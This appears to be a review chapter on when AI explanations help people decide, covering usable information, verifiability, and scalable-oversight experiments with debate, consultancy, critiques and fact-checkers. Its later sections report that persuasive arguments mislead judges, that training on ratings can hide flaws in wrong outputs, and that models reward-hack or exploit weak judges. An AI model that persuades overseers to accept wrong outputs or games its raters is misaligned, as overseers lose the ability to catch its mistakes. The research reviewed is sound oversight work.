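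*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a preregistered experiment in which the cases were easy to read. The 320 participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. They also saw a language model's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They learned the correct answer after each case.

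There was no evidence that explanations changed accuracy (p = 0.44) or the relationship between confidence and accuracy. The behavioural value of the explanations was therefore close to zero, as the theory predicts when an explanation restates facts that people can read at a glance. Participants also received a flat $5, so they had little financial reason to check anything.

However, people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups came from cases where the prediction was wrong. If the explanations had made checking easier, people should have followed wrong predictions less often. Participants seem to have acted more like the doctor who reads the summary instead of the scan, or who overrates the summary. They also could not easily skip the text,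 because it appeared word by word and the answer buttons appeared only at the end.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that explanations raise confidence in wrong answers too, but their readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. When the models were wrong, their average confidence was 3.46 out of 5 with only the forecast and its inputs, and 3.90 when they also had feature weights, accuracy statistics and a written narrative.

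Most of that rise was already present without the narrative. Across all answers, confidence was 3.81 with the weights and statistics and 3.92 when the narrative was added, but the increase was not significant. In a second experiment, the same comparison showed a significant increase, from 3.81 to 3.95. Narratives written for a different week raised confidence to 3.90 in that experiment. This increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), but it was not significantly smaller than the increase from the correct narratives. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

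The harm from narratives was clearest when Lukassen and colleagues made the forecasts unreliable by altering the inputs to be wrong for the season. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one. The narratives described the altered inputs as if they were normal. Attention does not require the same effort from a language model as from a person, so these results provide little evidence about rational inattention, but they show that a fluent account of a model's reasoning can make a problem in the data harder to detect.

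### Explanations that quote the question

People with more at stake may check more carefully. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in two quiz tournaments with prizes. Teams first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI (1.7%) or failed to adopt a correct AI answer when their own was wrong (3.9%).

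Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This fits the theory, since the players had a reason to check and could see the clue. But the study did not randomly assign explanations, and it gives no uncertainty interval for the figure. Gor and colleagues also caution that systems with high confidence may write better explanations or have easier questions. Teams cited explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of revised answers, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the two AI systems.

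Gor and colleagues then tested 57 features of the explanations, one at a time, to see which predicted players' choices and which predicted correct answers. The presence of quotation marks predicted, 70% of the time, which of two explanations players chose, but it only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. How well an explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, predicted correctness 76% of the time but had little influence on players. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Players can quickly see whether a quoted clue appears in the question, but deciding whether the answer follows from it takes much more work.

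## Explanations and the limits of computation

Some answers take far more work to find than to check. Suppose an AI system claims that 8,633 is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers) and explains that 8,633 = 89 × 97. The number determines its factors, so by the data-processing inequality the factors add no information, and a reader with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from them. A reader with pencil and paper who divided 8,633 by each prime number in turn would find a factor on the 24th attempt, but if she is given the factors, she can check the claim with one multiplication.

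The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer. The table assumes two factors of equal length, and multiplication by the method taught in schools.

| Digits in the number | Primes to try, at most | Single-digit multiplications to check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 9,592 | 25 |
| 20 | 455 million | 100 |
| 40 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 400 |

Some methods find factors faster than trying every prime, but no known method for ordinary computers is nearly as fast as multiplication. Computers can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For a reader with a computer, the factors are therefore less useful for showing that the number is composite than for supporting other claims, such as that it has a factor ending in 7.

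The check can confirm that 8,633 is composite, but it can't show that 8,633 is prime. If the two numbers don't multiply to 8,633, the explanation is wrong, but 8,633 might still be composite.

### Information that a limited reader can use

To measure what such a reader gains, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a restricted family of predictors, such as all linear models. *Usable information* is the amount by which a signal lowers the log loss of the best predictor in the family. With F for the family, S for the state and V for the signal,

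I_F(V → S) = H_F(S) − H_F(S | V)

H_F(S | V) is the lowest log loss that any predictor in the family can reach with the signal, and H_F(S) is the lowest without it. The family must include the option of ignoring the signal, so usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

The earlier example with two fair coins shows how computation can increase usable information. The state is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a reader sees both coins but can only give each coin a weight, add up the weights and convert the sum into a probability. Neither coin favours either state by itself, so she can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. Her loss is 1 bit with or without the coins, so they give her 0 bits of usable information. A reader with unlimited computation gets 1 bit from the same coins.

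Now a program adds a third entry, computed only from the two coins, that states whether they differ. The reader can put a very large weight on this entry and bring her loss as close to 0 as she likes, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can therefore violate the data-processing inequality.

Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same calculation differently, saying that a computed feature only makes existing information more usable and so does not violate the inequality.

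Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with enough computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any fact as the plain text. But a program that predicts from ordinary language can extract almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a model's internal representation can contain a lot of information about a label in a form that simpler predictors cannot use.

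Researchers can estimate usable information from a sample of cases, with an error typically proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Mutual information is much harder to estimate for images or text. However, the amount of usable information depends on which family of predictors someone chooses. In the coin example, the third entry adds 1 bit for a reader who can only add weights and nothing for one who can compare the coins. Nobody knows which family would match a particular doctor. An explanation can also increase usable information without changing any decision, because usable information is measured by log loss.

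### When showing the steps saves no work

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that this definition limits the work of running a predictor but not the work of finding it. The best predictor in a family might take more data or training than anyone has. They instead set a limit on computing time and look for the program P that, within this limit, gives the shortest total description of the data X:

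length of P + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))]

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to her.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a fixed calculation can greatly increase this apparent randomness. Their proof uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. If a generator stretches 256 random bits to a million, the string still has only 256 bits of entropy for an observer with unlimited computing power, but an efficient observer would find it almost as unpredictable as a million coin tosses. The extra information is useless to her, but the seed would be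 a very effective explanation because she could run the generator on it and reproduce the whole string. The unlimited observer could find the seed without help by trying all the possibilities.

In one of their experiments, an explanation would not save this kind of work. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, where each cell's new value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The starting row always determines the result. The models quickly learned to predict the result under one update rule, improved slowly under a second, and made no progress under a third, known as rule 30.

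For rule 30, an explanation could list the row after every update. Checking each row against the one before takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple steps, but a reader could work out the answer from the starting row in the same number of steps. Even a complete and accurate list saves her no work unless several people check different rows at once. By contrast, checking the factors of a large number takes far less work than finding them.

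### Scoring written rationales

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use usable information to measure what a written rationale adds to a question and its answer. Their baseline is a sentence that merely combines the two. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline states that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They trained two copies of a language model, T5 Large, to predict the answer. One copy, g′, saw only the baseline b, and the other, g, also saw the rationale r. The score for a rationale that supports answer y is

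log₂ g(y | r, b) − log₂ g′(y | b)

A rationale that raises the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.58 bits. On a set of common-sense questions, rationales written by people scored highest and the baseline sentences scored low. Two older measures, based on whether a model predicts the answer correctly, gave the baseline sentences high scores even though those sentences explain nothing.

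The baseline sentence contains the answer, so an ideal reader could copy it, and no rationale could raise the probability she assigns to it. Scores can be positive only because the trained models don't extract the answer from the baseline perfectly. Because the score measures support for an answer, right or wrong, a rationale for a wrong answer can score well. A high score is therefore not evidence that the rationale would help a reader catch mistakes. *RORA* (2024) builds another measure of written rationales on the same idea, with a different objective.

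### The argument that explanations must allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI system's answer. They focus mainly on *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. They compare useful explanations to *certificates* in computer science, which are proposed solutions that are quick to check even when they are hard to find. One example is a colouring of a network's points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding one may take exponentially long, but checking it only requires looking at each connection.

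A calculation by Fok and Weld shows how valuable verification can be. Suppose an AI system sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell from its explanation whether it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves. With q for the system's accuracy and h for the person's,

team accuracy = q + (1 − q) × h

With the system's advice, someone who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%. So a system can help people even when it is much less accurate than they are.

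As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of a study and a task. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance (the team doing better than either member alone). In five, including the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and two studies of factual questions, the explanations allowed verification and there was complementary performance. In the other three, there was complementary performance even though the explanations did not allow verification, but it also occurred when people saw only the system's answer and confidence.

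The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also differed from the rest in other ways. For example, two let people interact with the AI system. Complementary performance is also a much stricter standard than a positive behavioural value. The heatmaps in Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment raised people's accuracy, but the experiment is counted as a failure in this list because the AI system alone did better.

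Fok and Weld illustrate their argument with two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states it. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to find the mistake. If an explanation gives an obviously bad reason, the answer may still be right, and the reader has to solve the problem herself to find out.

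On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. The factors 89 and 97 are just as convincing if the system guessed them. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

They also suggest that partial verification can be enough, for example if a system highlights 90% of a route through a maze. In another example, which they did not test, a system predicts which of three exits has the shortest route. They expect that highlighting only the route to that exit would not help people much, but highlighting the shortest route to each exit would. However, a reader can quickly check only that the three routes are valid and compare their lengths. She would have to search the maze to tell whether the system had missed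 a shorter route to one of the exits.

### When less direct evidence helps

Guo and colleagues disagree. One of their objections, mentioned earlier, is that verifiability is useful only insofar as the explanation reveals the state directly. They also argue that less direct signals can help people make better use of what they know. One of their examples is a summary of the system's accuracy, which is the same for every case.

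Suppose a doctor would be right about 70 of 100 patients on her own, but always follows a system that is right about 55 of them. If she learns from the screen that the system is right 55% of the time, she can go back to her own judgement and be right about 15 more patients. Knowing the system's accuracy doesn't verify any prediction or help her tell one patient from another. The heatmap on the metal marker doesn't prove anything either, but it can change the decision about a biopsy.

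Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so they could reply that such a heatmap allows partial verification. But if anything that changes the probability of a right answer counts as verification, their claim rules out very little, and the two positions are nearly the same.

Guo and colleagues' reply also has a gap, because an explanation that doesn't reveal the state by itself can still allow verification. Suppose half the numbers in a list are composite and the rest are prime, and a system attaches a pair of smaller numbers to each. The pairs are real factors for the composite numbers and made up for the primes, but they look alike. Someone who sees only a pair learns nothing about whether the number is prime, so in Guo and colleagues' terms the explanation has an independent value of zero. Someone who also sees the number can find out with one multiplication. Their ideal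 reader could factor the number herself and wouldn't need the pair, so their benchmark doesn't capture why the pair is useful. Usable information can capture this if the family of predictors includes some that can multiply but none that can find factors.

Fok and Weld's account therefore fits tasks where the input determines the answer, the reader has the input, and checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Guo and colleagues' account is better for tasks where the answer remains uncertain and the reader has knowledge of her own to add.

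### Judgements without a short certificate

Many decisions people make with AI systems involve uncertainty. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, who distinguish *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from *judgmental* ones, which don't. In experiments with mathematical problems, a group needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. A demonstration requires shared concepts, enough information to determine the answer, listeners who know enough to recognise it, and a member with the ability, time and motivation to present it.

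A scan often doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, because patients with identical scans can differ in whether they are ill. A biopsy might settle the question, but it would be new evidence. Predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay have the same problem, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

People can check forecasts of this kind only by comparing many of them with their outcomes. If a system correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, about 61 to 79 of them will usually repay. A count far outside that range is evidence against the forecasts, but a single default is hardly evidence at all.

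Even when an answer is already determined, there may be no short proof of it. A single strong reply can show that a chess move is bad, but a player may have to work through a huge number of continuations to show that a move is the best one. Debate and critique between AI systems are attempts to reduce such claims to steps a person can check.

Parts of an uncertain judgement can be easy to verify. If an AI's rationale for diagnosing pneumonia cites a fever of 39°C and a raised white blood cell count, the doctor can check both in the patient's record within seconds. She still has to judge how much they raise the probability of pneumonia, which takes medical knowledge or data on many other patients.

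## Explanations for overseers of more capable AI systems

An *overseer* is anyone who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output. A doctor who checks a rationale against a patient's record could often have made the diagnosis herself, but other overseers must judge work that they could not have done. For example, a manager may have to accept or reject a computer program that she could not have written, from an AI system that is nearly always right. An explanation helps an overseer like her if it leads her to reject the few wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones.

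### How strong a warning must be

Suppose 95 of every 100 outputs are right and the overseer can only accept or reject them. Accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one cost nothing. Rejecting a right output costs C_r, and accepting a wrong one costs C_a. If the explanation contains a warning sign w, such as a step that looks mistaken, she should reject the output when

p(wrong | w) × C_a > p(right | w) × C_r

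By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

p(w | wrong) / p(w | right) > (0.95 / 0.05) × C_r / C_a = 19 × C_r / C_a

The left side is the warning's likelihood ratio. If both mistakes are equally bad, the warning must be more than 19 times as likely for wrong outputs as for right ones. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, a ratio above 1.9 is enough.

The same costs limit what any explanation can be worth. Without one, the overseer picks the cheaper of two policies, accepting everything or rejecting everything. A perfect explanation would remove all her losses, so the ceiling per output is

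the smaller of 0.05 × C_a and 0.95 × C_r

Suppose the explanations have a visible flaw for 4 of the 5 wrong outputs and for 10 of the 95 right ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.105 = 7.6. The table gives totals for 100 outputs, counting each rejected right output as a loss of 1.

| Cost of accepting a wrong output | Best policy without explanations | Ceiling for any explanation | Value of the visible flaws |
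|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept all | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Accept all | 50 | 30 |
| 19 | Either | 95 | 66 |
| 100 | Reject all | 95 | 0 |

If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the overseer should ignore the flaws, even though they appear in most of the wrong outputs, because rejecting all 14 flawed outputs would prevent four mistakes and cause ten. If accepting a wrong output is 100 times as bad, she rejects everything by default, so an explanation is useful only if it justifies accepting an output. For the absence of a flaw to do that, it would have to be more than 5.3 times as likely for right outputs as for wrong ones, and here it is only 4.5 times as likely.

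Explanations can add less when a system is better, unless its mistakes also do more harm. If 99 of 100 outputs are right, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is 99 and the ceiling is 1. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad, the required ratio is 9.9. The visible flaws have a ratio of only 7.6, so they no longer help.

An overseer can use a calibrated score to identify the outputs for which warnings are most useful. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an output are equally bad, a warning about an output with a score of 0.6 needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to change her decision. She will usually gain more by reading explanations for these outputs than for those with a score of 0.99.

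### What changes when the overseer knows less

An explanation computed from the input adds nothing for an ideal reader of that input, but this result gives little guidance here because the overseer is far from being such a reader. She may lack facts stored in the model's weights, which a rationale can supply. She may also be able to check parts of an output that she could not have produced.

Partial checks are especially valuable when the system is usually right, because they can avoid false alarms. Suppose every wrong output contains one false step out of ten, and the overseer has time to check three steps at random. She catches 30% of the wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, so her check exceeds any required ratio. If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the check prevents 1.5 errors per 100 outputs, whereas the visible flaws had no value.

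Training can weaken the link between explanations and correctness. Developers train language models partly on ratings by people or other models, and a convincing explanation can earn a high rating even when the output is wrong. Suppose such training removes the visible flaw from three of the four wrong outputs that had one, and changes nothing for the right outputs. The flaw then appears for 1 of 5 wrong outputs and 10 of 95 right ones, so it is 1.9 times as common among wrong outputs. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the value of checking for the flaw falls from 30 to 0.

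An ideal reader would know that the ratio had changed, but an overseer who learned to interpret flaws from an earlier version of the system might not. Outputs without a visible flaw look as reassuring as before, but they are now wrong 4.5% of the time, up from 1.2%.

### Answers, defences and debates

Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many of their experiments compare two kinds of explanation given to a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI system. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer, and in some versions the judge can ask it questions. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers.

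Consultancy is closer to how people usually use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In earlier experiments, human judges made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and better with either than without help. With stronger AI judges, accuracy after debate was 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for a judge who could read the text.

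Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate was better than consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. However, judges did reliably better with debate than without help only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. When the judges had the same material, the results were mixed. This fits the theory, since quotations from a hidden text give judges new information, while arguments about a problem they can already see can only save them work or supply background knowledge.

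More recent studies have asked human judges for their answers before and after the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development was true. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments in the second study.

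| Study | What judges saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One-sided argument | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

One-sided arguments did not raise accuracy in either study, and in the first they tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not the judges were right. Debate raised accuracy in both studies, but in the second the debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve. That group's percentages are consistent with 92 people, which would give its final accuracy of 57.6% a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, a range that includes chance.

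These experiments also give judges an easier problem than the overseer has. When half of the answers are wrong, any warning with a likelihood ratio above 1 improves decisions. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time, and equally often for right and wrong answers, her verdict has a ratio of 57.6 / 42.4, or 1.4. The weighted vote has a ratio of 1.88, and debate about COVID-19 has a ratio of 2.3. For a system that is right 95% of the time, a warning needs a ratio above 1.9 to justify rejecting an output when accepting a wrong one is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. Only the debate meets that threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio must be above 19, which is far higher than all three.

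Explanations helped AI judges less reliably. When Carro and colleagues gave judges no instructions about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after a one-sided argument. A developer who replaces human overseers with cheaper models therefore can't assume that the same explanations will help those models.

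### A single critique

A critique needs only one extra system, which reads the answer and states whether it agrees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared critique with the other formats on 976 programming problems. The judge could see the problem and the proposed program, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The system that wrote the program defended its own answer, whereas most consultants in earlier work defended an assigned one.

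They scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right programs and one for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts every program cannot score above 0.5, however many are right. The table shows the results for programs written by a model with 122 billion weights, and the smaller judge has 35 billion.

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Judge as large as the author model |
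|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Program and one-sided defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Program and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The one-sided defence added at most 0.03, while a single critique added between 0.05 and 0.19. Further rounds of debate added nothing. The critique added less when judges were stronger or instructions were better, because the results without it improved, as we would expect if explanations add less for readers closer to the ideal.

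Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of an author model with a judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. For three pairings, debate improved on the one-sided defence by 0.14 to 0.16. It made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. An overseer needs this kind of improvement when most outputs are right.

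For the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critique. In one pair, the judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims, but they call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

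Where critiques helped, the judges' macro-F1 was within 0.03 of the critic's own. A developer could have got about the same result by showing the judges only the critic's verdict, as a score. The reasons would be worth more to an overseer who could use them to catch the critic's mistakes, but these judges seem to have done little of that overall.

Two systems can also try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared this approach with debate, using one pair of systems and three judges. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed chain of steps, while stronger ones can learn from the conflict. The pattern is plausible, but cooperation would be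 riskier if both systems made the same mistake, because nobody would point it out.

### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed comparison of explanations for human overseers is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated.

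They first divided the work by the fact-checker's confidence. The fact-checker decided the cases where its confidence was above 0.62, and people decided the remaining 280 of the 1,918 cases. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3%.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
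| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise unassisted people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI evidence | 91.3% |

This division also limits how much explanations can add. If people had made no mistakes on the 280 cases, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%, so no explanation could have added more than 4.2 percentage points to the 89.3%. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points when people saw the search results and quotations.

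Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the two groups of ratings came from different rounds of the study. In the last round, unassisted people brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. A separate comparison within one round is better evidence that the quotations helped. Individual accuracy on the 280 cases was 73.3% with search results and quotations, significantly higher than without assistance. (The paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but its results for right and wrong verdicts imply about 67.4%.)

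Of the nine forms of assistance in that comparison, only the quotations gave a significant overall improvement. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. A debate between two such explanations, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it.

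A verdict that is right 60.5% of the time is a poor guide for people who are already more accurate. The quotations gave them evidence they would otherwise have had to find, and let them draw their own conclusions. This suggests withholding the system's verdict from an overseer when its confidence is low.

By the final round, individuals' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all cases. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than they were without help. Developers would need to repeat such tests as their overseers gain experience.

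Evidence also has to be in a form that exposes mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People given a detailed list of the steps missed small errors that had a large effect. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

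### When persuasion and information separate

An explanation can be persuasive without being informative. If an overseer finds explanations convincing equally often for right and wrong outputs, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she learns nothing from it about whether an output is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this separation can go. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a written conversation. AI systems changed these ratings by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters did. The systems wrote about 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Under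 these limits, the systems had no advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching since the main experiments.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People's suspicion that their partner was dishonest was barely correlated with the proportion of false claims (r = 0.05). Their sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

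These people were forming opinions on policy, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. An overseer with time and a reason to check might do better. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an explanation by how much an overseer feels she has learned from it. Limiting its length should make it less persuasive, but the study does not show whether doing so would make wrong outputs easier to recognise.

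Khan and colleagues measured more directly how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. They made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Judges then became less accurate, because this helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. When they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. In debate, an opponent can expose a false claim that the overseer would have missed, so training or selecting debaters to be persuasive partly rewards finding errors.

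This protection is incomplete. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one side's argument exploited a common bias in human reasoning. In the 196 such debates where judges wrote down their reasons, they sided with the debater exploiting the bias 121 times (62%). Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although the samples for each type of reasoning were small.

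Researchers have also begun to use debate during training, when models learn to give persuasive explanations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied models trained on another AI system's ratings. Reward hacking means earning high ratings without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method. They also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

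### An audit using internal features

Summaries of a model's internal features avoid part of this problem, because the model does not optimize them for a reader's approval. They are useful only if the auditor can interpret them. In Guo and colleagues' toxic-comment audit, the simulated auditor interpreted them only partly.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and showed the auditor between one and five of the most important features, each with a short description. For an ideal reader, the attainable value levelled off at three features. The table shows the measured gains in accuracy over seeing no features.

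| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The auditor was the language model Qwen3-14B, so these figures do not measure how much a human auditor would gain. The same model wrote the feature descriptions. If a description missed a feature's connection to toxic training data, the auditor could not recover it.

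The instructions also differed. Only the version with features described the auditor as a security analyst and included a question about exposure to harmful content during training. This probably had little effect, because the auditor with one feature also received the longer instructions and did no better.

The ideal reader had another advantage because the researchers estimated its performance from cases where they knew which model had produced the output. Qwen3-14B had no such cases, so it had to guess how each feature related to the training data. Guo and colleagues suggest training auditors to use more of the information. Developers could provide practice cases by training models with and without a known problem, as the researchers did here.

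A small gain on each prompt could matter in a real audit, where the auditor normally examines a single model and can try many prompts. Suppose she is right 54% of the time on each prompt, whichever kind of model she has, and her errors are independent. A majority vote over 1,000 prompts would then be right more than 99% of the time. But if she misunderstands what a feature means, she will make the same mistake on many prompts, and trying more prompts will not correct it.
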